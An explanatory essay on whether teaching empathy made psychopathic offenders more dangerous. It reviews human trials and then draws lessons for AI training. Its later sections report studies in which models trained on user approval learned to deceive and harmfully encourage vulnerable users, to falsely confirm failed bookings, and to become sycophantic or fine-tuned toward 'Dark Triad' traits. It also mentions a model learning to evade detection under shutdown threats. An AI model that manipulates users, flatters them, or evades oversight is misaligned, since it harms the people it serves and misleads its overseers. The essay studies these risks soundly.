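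Caldwell and Van Rybroek hope for what The Atlantic calls a cognitive conscience, an understanding that life goes better for people who follow the rules. The staff also don't say they produce empathy. Carl, who had scored 38 out of 40 as a boy, went on to run a funeral home. He said he had to train himself to show empathy to grieving clients, and that it now comes naturally. His sister has watched him show it superbly and can't tell whether he means it. He has also slapped his wife, and he went to jail after pulling her hair and snatching their baby from her. Caldwell told the reporter this "counts as a good outcome for a Mendota guy", because Carl wasn't robbing or shooting people.

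To isolate the effect of empathy training, researchers could give all the boys the usual Mendota programme and choose half at random for extra sessions on understanding and sharing other people's feelings. About 80 boys in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share who become violent. That would be a smaller increase in the odds of violence than Oak Ridge seemed to cause in psychopathic men. The expanded centre could probably treat enough high-scoring boys for this trial within a few years.

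## Experiments that taught people to understand others

Oak Ridge and Mendota combined lessons about other people with punishments, rewards and constant company. Other researchers have taught such lessons largely without these additions, and several assigned people to the lessons at random, so any later difference between the groups probably came from the teaching. Few of these people were psychopathic, but if understanding others tends to make people exploit them, these experiments should still show some sign of it.

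### Three-year-olds who learned to lie

Theory of mind is the knowledge that other people have their own wishes and beliefs, and that those beliefs may be false. Most children acquire it in their first few years, and cognitive empathy depends on it.

Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, tested whether teaching children to understand others' thoughts also helps them deceive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the game they used. A child hid a candy under one of two cups while the researcher wasn't looking. When asked where it was, the child pointed to a cup, and the researcher always picked that one, so the child could win the candy only by pointing to the wrong cup. A child who won ten candies got to keep a favourite sticker.

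The researchers selected 42 children, about three years old, who had told the truth in all ten rounds and so had won nothing. They randomly assigned some to six training sessions on what other people think. In one exercise, a child learned that a pencil box didn't contain pencils and then had to work out what somebody else would expect to find in it. The other children had lessons about physical concepts such as quantity. Afterwards, the trained children began to deceive the researcher consistently and were significantly more likely to lie than the others. The difference lasted at least 30 days.

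This is good evidence that understanding other minds can cause deception, but not that the children became less kind. Lying was the only way to win the game, and the adult lost only a candy. In the model of exploitation described earlier, that harm is close to zero, so even a child who cared a good deal about others had little reason not to lie.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that the children without the training also lied more as they kept playing. The training may therefore have sped up something that most children learn anyway.

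Later research supports a weaker version of the finding. Gao and colleagues cite two meta-analyses from 2021 that found a small positive link between theory of mind and lying. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Children who understood that people want different things, or that a person may not know something, later lied more. Understanding false beliefs, which the pencil-box exercise teaches, didn't predict later lying. This leaves some doubt about which part of the training mattered, but it doesn't contradict the experiment, because a skill can lead a child to lie even if it isn't the usual reason children lie at that age.

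Understanding other minds also helps children tell kind lies. Gao and colleagues gave 9- and 10-year-olds a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper, from a researcher who said she had chosen it herself. They selected 66 children who had admitted they didn't like it. About half had four weekly lessons on stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, bluffs and jokes, and the rest read stories about physical events. Two weeks later, the children got another bad present. Each child got one point for a polite lie and another for backing it up plausibly. The children who had studied other people's minds averaged 0.81 and the others 0.21. Six months later the averages were 0.38 and 0.44, and the gain in understanding had also disappeared.

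In one training story, a girl gets her friend off a swing by inventing a message from the friend's mother. The lessons included this selfish lie, but the test only gave the children a chance to tell a polite one, so the experiment can't show whether they also became better at selfish lies. Each group had a single teacher, who may have accounted for some of the difference.

Other studies of young children fit the idea that theory of mind is a general social skill. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the hiding game so that a lie would win something for somebody else. Among 109 children aged three to five, those who understood false beliefs better told more of these lies. In a study by O'Connor and Evans, cited in *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, preschoolers with better theory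 of mind cheated less in a guessing game.

### Adults who think about a rival

Adults already know how to lie, so researchers usually ask them to imagine a situation from somebody else's point of view instead of teaching them a new skill. Psychologists call this perspective taking. It isn't clear that it makes people better at judging what the other person thinks, though most people expect it to.

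Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006), in *When perspective taking increases taking*, studied how people share limited resources. According to *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, the researchers asked half of the participants how much it would be fair for them to take. The other half first considered what would be fair for others. Those who considered others said that a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but when they could actually take some of the resource, they took more than those who had thought only about themselves.

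The researchers explain their results in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) by arguing that imagining other people's thoughts can lead us to expect selfishness from them, particularly when we are competing with them, and so to take more to avoid losing out. For example, if four flatmates share a small hot-water tank, one who imagines the others all planning long showers may get up early and use most of the water instead of taking an ordinary shower.

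In companion experiments, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) argued that the effect depends on what people notice when they think about others. Someone who believes he did most of the work on a project may look at his colleagues' contributions, find them small, and feel more unfairly treated than before.

In an experiment by Pierce and colleagues (2013), described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, participants recalled either a competitor or someone they had cooperated with, and some of them took that person's perspective. They then worked on anagrams and reported how many they had solved. Anyone who reported more than two was exaggerating. Those who had taken a competitor's perspective exaggerated more than those who had taken a cooperative partner's. Pierce and colleagues think people do this to protect themselves from being exploited. If so, perspective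 taking made them suspicious rather than better at cheating.

Competition encourages cheating even without perspective taking. Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Whatever it takes to win*, found that people used more deception against rivals than against other competitors. So researchers can't show that perspective taking did harm just by comparing competitors with partners. They also need people who recalled a competitor without taking that person's perspective.

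These results deserve some caution because many well-known social psychology experiments from that period gave weaker results or none when other teams repeated them. The outcomes were also minor, such as taking too much of a shared resource or inflating a score, and they followed within minutes of the instruction. Pierce and colleagues' work supports the claim that competition can make perspective taking backfire, but it doesn't show that years of empathy therapy would make a man violent.

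### Mentalisation therapy for men on probation

The most relevant experiment with offenders tested mentalisation-based treatment, which aims to strengthen people's understanding of their own and other people's minds. *Mentalization for Offending Adult Males (MOAM)*, the trial's protocol (Fonagy, Yakeley and colleagues, 2020), sets out the theory that picturing what a victim is going through normally stops people from hurting him, but some men lose this ability when they feel rejected or disrespected, and then attack. The therapy tries to make the ability more robust. Groups of up to eight men, with two clinicians, discuss recent violent incidents, work out what everyone involved was thinking and feeling, and challenge one another's accounts. If teaching antisocial men about other people's minds makes them more dangerous, this therapy should have that effect.

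In *Mentalisation-based treatment for antisocial personality disorder* (2025), Fonagy, Simes and colleagues recruited 313 aggressive men with antisocial personality disorder who were on probation in England and Wales. They randomly assigned 157 to a year of weekly group sessions and monthly individual sessions in addition to ordinary probation, and 156 to probation alone. The main measure was an interview about aggressive acts, weighted by severity. The interviewers didn't know who had received the therapy. The results below are from their paper and from an independent review of it, National Elf Service's *Mentalisation-based therapy for anti-social personality disorder shows promise in rare prison-based trial*.

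| Outcome | Result for the therapy group compared with probation alone |
|---|---|
| Aggression score at 12 months | 73.5 points lower (95% interval 33.2 to 113.7 lower) |
| Aggression score at 24 months | 25.4 points lower (60.1 lower to 9.2 higher) |
| Offences over three years | Ratio 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20) |
| Offences in the third year | Ratio 0.54 (0.36 to 0.81) |

The therapy group's average aggression score fell from 158 to 90 over the first year, while the probation group's rose from 169 to 186. A year after the therapy ended, the gap between the groups was about a third as large and could easily have been due to chance.

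The interviewers did not know who had been in therapy, but the men did. A man who has spent a year learning to talk about his violence may describe it differently, so the police records are a useful check. They show no overall difference in offending. The charity Anna Freud, some of whose researchers supported the trial, nevertheless announced it under the headline *New therapy reduces reoffending in male offenders with antisocial personality disorder*, which is true only of the third year.

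If offending was equal over three years but much lower for treated men in the third, it must have been higher for them in the first two. If the untreated men's offences were spread evenly over the three years, the treated men committed roughly 23% more in the first two. This could be a temporary harm of the therapy, but it may be largely because the treated men spent less time in custody. *Cost-effectiveness of a mentalisation-based treatment for antisocial personality disorder* (Barrett, Simes and colleagues, 2026) had complete data on 53 men. Of these, the men on probation alone spent 7.0 of the first 24 months in custody, and the treated men spent 4.5. The treated men were therefore free for about 14% longer, which would account for more than half of the excess, though 53 men are too few to rely on.

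Missing data are the trial's biggest weakness. Barrett and colleagues count usable 12-month aggression scores for only 108 of the 313 men, whereas the protocol called for 95 in each group. Fonagy and colleagues estimated the missing scores statistically, which works well only if the men who missed their interviews resembled attendees with the same recorded characteristics. If the angriest treated men stayed away, the therapy would look better than it was.

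It is also unclear how the psychopathic men did. The protocol listed about eight characteristics that might change the therapy's effect, including age, anxiety, drinking and drug use, but not psychopathy, and the planned measures didn't include a psychopathy checklist. Perhaps a third of the men, about 100, would have met a usual cut-off for psychopathy, judging by how common it is among offenders with antisocial personality disorder. A benefit to the other 200 could hide harm to these men. Screening also excluded men who weren't motivated enough for group therapy, which probably removed some of the most psychopathic candidates.

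A smaller trial gives a little evidence about such people. *A randomized controlled trial comparing mentalization-based therapy with the unified protocol* (Mohajerin, Shamsi and Howard, 2024) studied 108 people who had both antisocial and borderline personality disorders, a combination that clinicians associate with high psychopathy. They were randomly assigned to mentalisation therapy or a shorter treatment. Psychopathic traits, anger and impulsivity fell in both groups, but by 36 months almost all the improvement had disappeared. These results don't suggest that learning about other minds made people worse than they had been, but the trial had no untreated group and measured traits and symptoms rather than crimes.

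Neither trial tested the teaching of empathy on its own. The men on probation could have up to about 75 hours of contact with clinicians, and the therapy also covered their own feelings and how to control their aggression. The comparison group received nothing equivalent. Fonagy and colleagues found that the therapy seemed to work by making men less uncertain about their own and other people's mental states. But the men reported their own certainty and aggression, so a man who wanted to seem reformed could have improved his scores on both. Several of the researchers helped develop the therapy, and according to the protocol, future trials should involve the therapy's developers as little as possible.

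### Victim empathy in English prisons

The largest evaluation of a programme that included empathy work found slightly more reoffending among participants. The Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme in England and Wales put men in groups of eight for about 180 hours. The men challenged the beliefs they used to justify their offences, gave accounts that agreed with their victims' statements, and did exercises meant to increase their empathy for victims.

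Mews, Di Bella and Purver (2017), in *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme*, compared 2,562 men who started the programme between 2000 and 2012 with 13,219 who didn't. They used propensity scores to match the men on 87 factors and followed them for an average of 8.2 years after release. In the treated group, 10.0% committed a new sexual offence, compared with 8.0% of the matched men, a difference of about 50 men. The gap was 0.2 percentage points after two years and 2.1 points among the men they could follow for seven years.

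Treated men had a higher overall rate of sexual reoffending, but the only specific kind of offence that significantly more of them committed was making, possessing or distributing indecent images of children (4.4% compared with 2.9% in the comparison group). That difference is large enough to account for most of the overall gap, and a man who downloads images doesn't have to win anybody's trust. If the programme had taught men to manipulate victims, we would expect more offences involving direct contact with a child or an adult, but the two groups did not differ significantly in those offences.

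The programme may not have caused the increase. Mews and colleagues had no good measure of deviant sexual interests, which may be the best predictor of sexual reoffending. Staff considered signs of sadism or sexual interest in children when deciding which men to treat first, so the treated men may have been more dangerous in ways the matching could not detect. Mews and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor would have to more than double both the odds of treatment and the odds of reoffending for the data to fit a two-point benefit. A weaker factor would be enough to account for the apparent harm.

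Even if the programme did cause harm, nobody can tell which part was responsible, because all the treated men took the whole programme and about a third also started other courses for sex offenders. An earlier evaluation by Friendship and colleagues, summarised by Mews and colleagues, compared men treated between 1992 and 1994 with untreated men. Two years after release, the groups had about the same rate of sexual reconviction, but 4.6% of the treated men had a new conviction for a sexual or violent offence, compared with 8.1% of the untreated men. The prison service later phased out the victim-empathy exercises, along with the work on justifications and offence accounts, because research on what predicts sexual reoffending had cast doubt on all three. That suggests the exercises were ineffective, which is a much weaker criticism than calling them dangerous.

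### Children who miss fear in a face

Some researchers try to teach callous children to notice other people's distress. Such children often have trouble recognising fear and sadness, partly because they look less at other people's eyes. In 2012, Dadds and colleagues taught young people to pay more attention to the eyes. The young people then got better at recognising fear and sadness, and their social behaviour improved (summarised in *Impact VR*, Thomson, Perera and colleagues, 2025).

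It is uncertain how long this improvement lasts. Thomson and colleagues cite evidence that it persists even in young people with very callous traits. But *Reflexive Gaze Shifts and Fear Recognition Deficits in Children with Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Centifanti, Stickle and colleagues, 2021) says that earlier attempts had no lasting effect on children's ability to recognise fear. The review *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* says that no treatment had yet been proven for children with both conduct problems and callousness, but it lists several promising ones, including a programme that teaches children as young as three and a half to recognise and name emotions.

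Thomson and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 110 young people aged 10 to 17 who had conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent aggression and rule-breaking. Half used a virtual-reality program in four weekly sessions of about 25 minutes each. They identified emotions in faces, including faces partly covered by masks or sunglasses, practised controlling their own feelings, and chose how to respond in simulated arguments. The other half had a single 25-minute lesson, with slides, on where to look in a face and what each emotion looks like.

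Three months after the trial began, both the young people and their caregivers reported fewer callous traits in the virtual-reality group. Caregivers also reported fewer conduct problems, and the young people reported less reactive, or angry, aggression. The groups did not differ significantly in proactive aggression, which is planned and serves a purpose.

The last result is the most relevant to the manipulation theory, which predicts more planned aggression after training. The trial found no significant increase, but it couldn't rule out a small one. The young people's planned aggression scores were already low, about a quarter of their angry aggression scores, so a decrease would also have been hard to detect.

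Both groups learned to read faces, so the study compared more training with less. The virtual-reality group also practised calming down and settling arguments, with feedback from the program, and any of this could have caused the improvement. The young people and their caregivers rated the outcomes themselves and presumably knew which version they had received. The paper also lists the company behind the program among the authors' affiliations. A few questionnaires over three months are far weaker evidence than court records over several years.

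### What turns understanding into exploitation

People in these experiments tended to use what they learned for whatever the situation rewarded. The children in Ding's study lied when lying could win them a sticker, and those in Gao's study told polite lies when these could spare somebody's feelings. The young people in Thomson's study practised in a program that encouraged them to settle conflicts, and they reported fewer angry outbursts. However, the researchers chose which behaviour to look for. Gao's study did not offer children candy for deceiving an adult, and they might have done it if it had.

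By the same reasoning, Oak Ridge should have made patients better at sounding insightful, because it rewarded them for it. This would help explain why staff recommended psychopathic patients for early release as often as other patients, but not why the psychopathic patients were more violent years later.

Competition matters mainly because of what it leads people to expect of others. The adults in Epley's experiments took more after only imagining that others would be greedy, without learning anything new about them. Mentalisation therapy does nearly the opposite, because clinicians and other group members challenge a man who assumes that everyone is against him. Teaching someone about other people may therefore do harm if it makes him more suspicious, and good if it corrects a mistaken suspicion. Oak Ridge patients had good reason to be suspicious of one another. But suspicion, like abuse,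 can explain the 1992 result only if psychopathic men reacted to it differently from the other patients.

The Oak Ridge researchers proposed that the effect of such training depends on a person's existing concern for others, but much less evidence bears on this. The idea is plausible, and the model shows how it could work. But the trial that counted offences didn't plan to measure psychopathy, and the trials that measured callous traits didn't count offences. Ding's experiment doesn't settle this either, because ordinary children will also deceive someone when the victim loses almost nothing.

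In the trials with antisocial men and with callous young people, the clearest improvement, while it lasted, was in anger and impulsive aggression. That makes sense if a lot of violence starts when somebody misreads a look or a remark as an insult. Planned exploitation doesn't depend on such mistakes, and the one trial that measured planned aggression separately found no significant change in it. The trials therefore suggest only that a callous person who learns to understand others may lose his temper less often, at least for a while, and go on using people about as much as before.

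## What the findings imply for training AI systems

AI developers want their systems to work out what people mean, what they want and how they feel, because a system that misreads its users isn't very useful. The best-known explanation of the Oak Ridge result suggests that a system that understands people better, but is no more careful about harming them, might just get better at manipulating them.

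Taking this seriously doesn't require an opinion on whether AI systems have feelings. For practical purposes, a system has concern for people to the extent that it will give up something its training rewards, such as a user's approval, to avoid harming somebody. A system could have that concern without feeling anything. It could also express sympathy movingly and have no concern for people.

### The argument by analogy

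The argument has four steps:

1. Training a system to predict people's beliefs, wishes and feelings gives it a skill.
2. The skill doesn't bring concern with it. Whether the system also becomes more careful with people depends on what its training rewards.
3. A system with no concern will use the skill in whatever way earns the most reward.
4. Deceiving or pressuring people sometimes earns more than honesty does, so a more skilled system will do it more often and more successfully.

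This argument doesn't depend on Oak Ridge. The illustrative model of exploitation leads to the same conclusion about people using made-up numbers. Oak Ridge seemed to provide a real case in which the harm was large enough to show up in police records. If the extra violence there came from punishment or from the hospital's release decisions, Oak Ridge is no longer an example of the argument, but the reasoning is unaffected.

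Step 2 is the most doubtful. Training that improves a skill can also increase or reduce concern, and nobody can tell which from the logic alone.

In 2012 the pseudonymous researcher Gwern compiled *Notes on Psychopathy* for the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI. The introduction cites Harris and Rice's 2006 review for the claim that some therapies only made psychopaths better manipulators. But Gwern's question about AI was why we should expect an AI system to be nice to us if psychopaths are healthy people who had an ordinary upbringing and are amoral anyway. That question relies on the existence of psychopaths, not on what therapy does to them, so it would still be a good one if the Oak Ridge result were a fluke.

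In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) came closer to the four steps. They argued that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on cognitive empathy and neglected affective empathy. A system that can tell when people are most vulnerable but doesn't share their distress could use that knowledge against them. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) repeat this argument in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, but they cite no treatment studies and rely on surveys and laboratory research about people with antisocial traits. The two papers also aren't independent, because the psychologist Jonas Kaplan co-wrote both.

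The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, another co-author of the 2023 paper, proposed a remedy with Kingson Man in 2019, according to USC Dornsife's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026). They suggested that designers give a machine internal variables that represent its own health, which it would try to keep in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance. Damasio says such a machine must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

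This would build concern in directly, but the designer would still have to decide which actions upset the balance, which is much the same problem as deciding what to reward. The same article warns that threatening an AI system with shutdown might teach it to evade detection, and a machine designed to protect its own health would seem to have more reason to do that.

### Creating psychopathic traits with a questionnaire

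Lulla and colleagues deliberately tried to produce narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) in language models, which learn to write by predicting text. Psychologists call these three traits the Dark Triad. The researchers filled in questionnaires that measure the traits in people, choosing the most extreme answers, and used the completed questionnaires to fine-tune seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrow set of examples.

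The training sets were tiny. The Machiavellian set had 36 items, which is the figure usually quoted. The narcissistic set had 40 and the psychopathic set had 64, although OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the 64 for its own models. Lulla and colleagues then tested the trained models on different questionnaires, moral dilemmas and a game that rewarded lying.

| Average result | Before training | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
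|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Affective dissonance scale (1 to 5, where a low score means more pleasure at others' pain) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Harmful acts endorsed in dilemmas where the harm has no good justification | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
| Selfish lies told, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

The trained models rated their understanding of others as highly as before, or higher, while their answers about other people's suffering became much nastier. This resembles the popular picture of the psychopath, but the cognitive empathy score is a self-rating, and no test checked whether the models could read people. The experiment changed what stands in for concern but did not measure skill, whereas the argument by analogy is about raising skill.

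Machiavellian training raised the models' psychopathy scores to 3.86 on a five-point scale, higher than the 3.58 that psychopathic training produced. The training therefore seems to have made the models generally villainous rather than giving them the traits of a particular disorder.

The models may also have been role-playing. The researchers told each model that it was simulating a personality profile for research and should emulate the relevant traits, so a model that was only following instructions would have scored badly too. They add that the trained models had become poor at following instructions in general and tended to give the short answers they had been trained to give.

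Lulla and colleagues compare their AI models with 318 adults who answered similar questions, and say that the patterns match. The human data partly support this for psychopathy. Adults with low affective empathy tended to score high on psychopathy, and a statistical model built from the adults' other answers predicted about half of the variation in psychopathy scores. The match for narcissism is much weaker. The researchers point out that cognitive empathy was raised in both narcissistic people and the narcissistic AI models, but for people whose data weren't used to build it, their statistical model predicted narcissism slightly worse than guessing the average.

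The same method also worked in reverse, which is more useful for this argument. When the researchers trained models on the opposite answers, the average score for dark traits fell from 2.73 to 1.89. A few dozen sentences moved the trait in both directions, which no therapist has done with a psychopathic man. But a low score for dark traits isn't the same as concern for others. Lulla told USC Dornsife that when she merely prompted chatbots to be very caring, they became "just kind of neutral".

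### What models learn when approval is the reward

Steps 3 and 4 of the argument have better experimental support. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A second model simulated the users and their ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers fine-tuned the first model to make approved replies more likely, then repeated the process.

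They chose four situations in which the user's approval and interests could conflict. In one, a user who wanted to take drugs or steal something rated the chatbot highly for encouraging him. In another, the chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The starting model had already received safety training and behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds it was encouraging the drug user and telling travellers that their failed bookings had gone through.

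Williams and colleagues then trained the model with mostly sensible users. In the therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to identify these users and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else decent advice.

This experiment is the clearest demonstration that a system can use information about a person to decide whom to exploit. But the parallel with Oak Ridge is loose. The psychopathic men supposedly arrived callous and learned a skill, whereas this model started out well behaved and learned to exploit people because doing so earned higher ratings. The experiment is strong evidence for step 2's claim that everything depends on what the training rewards, but it provides little evidence about whether understanding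 people is dangerous in itself.

Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them against the evidence) missed most of the harm. The manipulative models often scored about the same as before, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference at all. The Oak Ridge evaluators would have had the same trouble if they hadn't measured psychopathy.

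Spot checks can miss harm that affects only a small share of users. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none of them. Even if the model treats every susceptible user badly, only about two conversations in the sample would show it, on average.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice, though it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to avoid bad ratings more subtly, by talking people out of their trips. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

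All the users were simulated, and the largest model Williams and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which the raters were people and the trained model got better at convincing them that its wrong answers were right. The stakes were lower than in encouraging drug use, but the result makes it harder to attribute the effect to the use of simulated users alone.

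### Training a model to sound kind

Some developers train their systems to seem warm and friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this changes. They collected real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer without changing the content, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. Then they asked the models questions with checkable answers, on subjects such as medicine, trivia and conspiracy theories.

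Warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models, on average. The increase was 8.6 points on the medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four sets of questions. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

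As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold, blunt style and trained three of the models on those. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the errors. The warm models, apart from the smallest, did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't lost general ability.

The researchers suspect that warmth and tact go together in human writing, and that a model trained on warm replies also learns to spare people's feelings. The children who learned to tell polite lies about a disappointing present did something similar. But a polite lie about a medicine can do much more harm than one about a present.

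Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to sound more caring, and the models served their users worse, especially unhappy users. This is closer to what the sceptics feared at Oak Ridge, where patients learned to talk as though they had changed. It isn't manipulation, because the warm models had nothing to gain by agreeing with anyone, and nobody had taught them to read people better.

### Persuasion without reading the listener

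If understanding people makes a system better at manipulating them, a persuasive system should gain a lot from knowing about the person it is talking to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) has data to test this. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue, and the researchers measured how much each person's agreement with a statement changed on a 100-point scale, compared with people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

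Telling the model about the listener made it only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave it the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, party and other details. Across all versions, this added 0.43 points to the effect, and never more than one. Telling the model to use moral reframing, which adapts an argument to the listener's values, worked worse than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

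Giving more facts, or claims that looked like facts, did increase persuasion. An instruction to focus on information raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They used more than 56,000 earlier conversations to build a scoring model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. For open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A different method, fine-tuning on conversations that had gone well, made claims 4.9 points more accurate but no more persuasive.

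So the pressure to persuade made the models somewhat less accurate, as we'd expect from step 4. But lying doesn't seem to be what made them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

This is some of the best evidence against a simple version of the analogy, though it has limits. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were about policies, where facts matter. Insight into the person might help much more in a romance scam or a dispute with an anxious customer. Conversation was also 41 to 52% more persuasive than a fixed written message from the same model, so responding to the listener may have helped, even if knowing his age and party didn't. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

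### Learning to please the grader

An Oak Ridge patient's release depended on people who judged his progress, so he had a reason to learn what they wanted to hear. Similarly, in much AI training, a program or another model scores each answer, and the training strengthens whatever scores well. A model could learn to do the task or to give answers that the scorer rates highly, and as long as both lead to the same answers, nobody can tell from the scores which it has learned.

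In Wen and colleagues' study, a model learned to pass off wrong answers as correct, which is the closest parallel to the patient who convinces his therapist. Barbaree's follow-up of sex offenders found that good behaviour in treatment didn't predict who would reoffend. Similarly, a high score from the judge used to train a model is weak evidence of how the model will act when its actions affect someone else.

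The parallel with Oak Ridge is closer for chatbots that learn from their own users' ratings than for models trained on paid raters' scores. An Oak Ridge patient lived with many of his judges and could work out what each of them wanted. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

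Reading a model's reasoning may be an unreliable way to detect harmful intent. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write private notes before it replied to the user. In them, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and writing them almost never led it to drop the advice. It also quite often showed a willingness to deceive people, supposedly for their own benefit. Such notes may not reflect how a model really arrives at its answer, so they can't prove what it was trying to do. But a model can evidently write with concern about someone while encouraging them to harm themselves, so kind words are poor evidence of concern.

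### Where the analogy fails

The biggest difference from therapy is that developers can change a model's dispositions as well as its skills. A psychiatrist meets a psychopathic man when the man is twenty or older, and can do little except talk to him, drug him or change his surroundings. A study of 1,090 pairs of teenage twins, excerpted in *Notes on Psychopathy*, attributed most of the variation in psychopathic personality to genes and almost none to the home that twins share. A developer can adjust any part of a model and can start again if the result is bad. Williams and colleagues made a well-behaved model worse in a few rounds, and Lulla and colleagues moved models' scores for dark traits both up and down, so a model's dispositions don't seem to be fixed.

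The three-year-olds who learned to deceive an adult for candy had not understood false beliefs until somebody taught them, but language models learn a great deal about people by predicting human writing, before any developer decides whether to teach them social skills. Skipping empathy training therefore wouldn't leave a model ignorant of how people feel. The developer's main choice is what to reward afterwards.

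Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, finds that AI systems and psychopaths both lack moral emotions such as guilt and can both pursue goals efficiently. But she says the comparison fits only "successful" psychopaths, who are calculating and controlled, and not impulsive ones, who can't hold a job or stay out of fights. The treatment studies are about men in prisons and secure hospitals, many of whom had lost control of themselves at least once. So the psychopaths who most resemble AI systems have largely not been treated and followed up.

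Nerantzi also stresses that psychopaths and AI systems lack emotions for different reasons. She quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only from words, reading and his own imagination. That is a fair description of how a language model learns about emotions. But Abbott was a conscious person who could in principle have felt them, and there isn't enough evidence that AI systems can feel anything.

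AI systems aren't psychopathic by nature just because they lack feelings, though USC Dornsife's article comes close to saying they are. Guilt and compassion restrain most people, so a person without them is missing an important safeguard. A machine might have other safeguards. A chess program feels nothing for its opponents, but nothing in its design would lead it to hurt them. A system's lack of feelings isn't enough to predict how it will behave when harming someone would help it achieve its goals.

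Punishment probably also works differently on models than on psychopathic people, who are slow to learn from it. In one card game in *Notes on Psychopathy*, every card wins at first, and then the share of winning cards gradually falls to zero. Most people stop playing, but psychopathic adults often go on until they have lost everything they won. Polaschek thinks that punishment also makes such men hostile. Nothing suggests that a low score makes a model resentful. The nearest equivalent is the booking task, where removing one kind of dishonesty from the training data led the model to another kind that the filter didn't catch.

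The human result rests on about ten additional violent men in one very strange hospital, so it is too uncertain to support a forecast about anything else. More recent human trials found no clear sign that lessons in understanding others make people more exploitative, and Science News reported that simple computer programs showed early promise in helping psychopathic prisoners become more aware of the people around them.

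### Better tests than Oak Ridge allowed

Researchers can copy an AI model exactly, train one copy and leave the other alone, so that the two differ only in their training. The evaluators of Oak Ridge couldn't do this with offenders. They had to match them on age and criminal history, and hidden differences could remain between those who were sent for treatment and those who weren't. A third copy of the model should get the same amount of training on something unrelated, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with their cold replies, because any fine-tuning can have side effects.

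A direct test of the analogy would use four groups, like the comparison behind the claim about psychopaths. Researchers would start with an ordinary model and a copy they had made indifferent to harm, perhaps by a better version of Lulla and colleagues' method. They would train half the copies of each to understand people and train the other half on something unrelated. Then they would separately measure each model's skill at predicting what a person believes or feels, and its conduct when it could gain by misleading that person.

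| Skill after the lessons | Conduct when manipulation pays | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Worse only in the indifferent copies | The harm depends on a lack of concern, as Rice and colleagues supposed |
| Better | Worse in both kinds of copy | The lessons themselves reward exploitation or weaken restraint |
| Better | No worse in either | Understanding people isn't what limits manipulation in this setting |
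| No better | Worse | Something other than skill did the harm, as with warmth training |

A single score for "empathy" or "social ability" would hide all of these distinctions. It could easily rise for a model that became better at recognizing people's feelings and more willing to exploit them.

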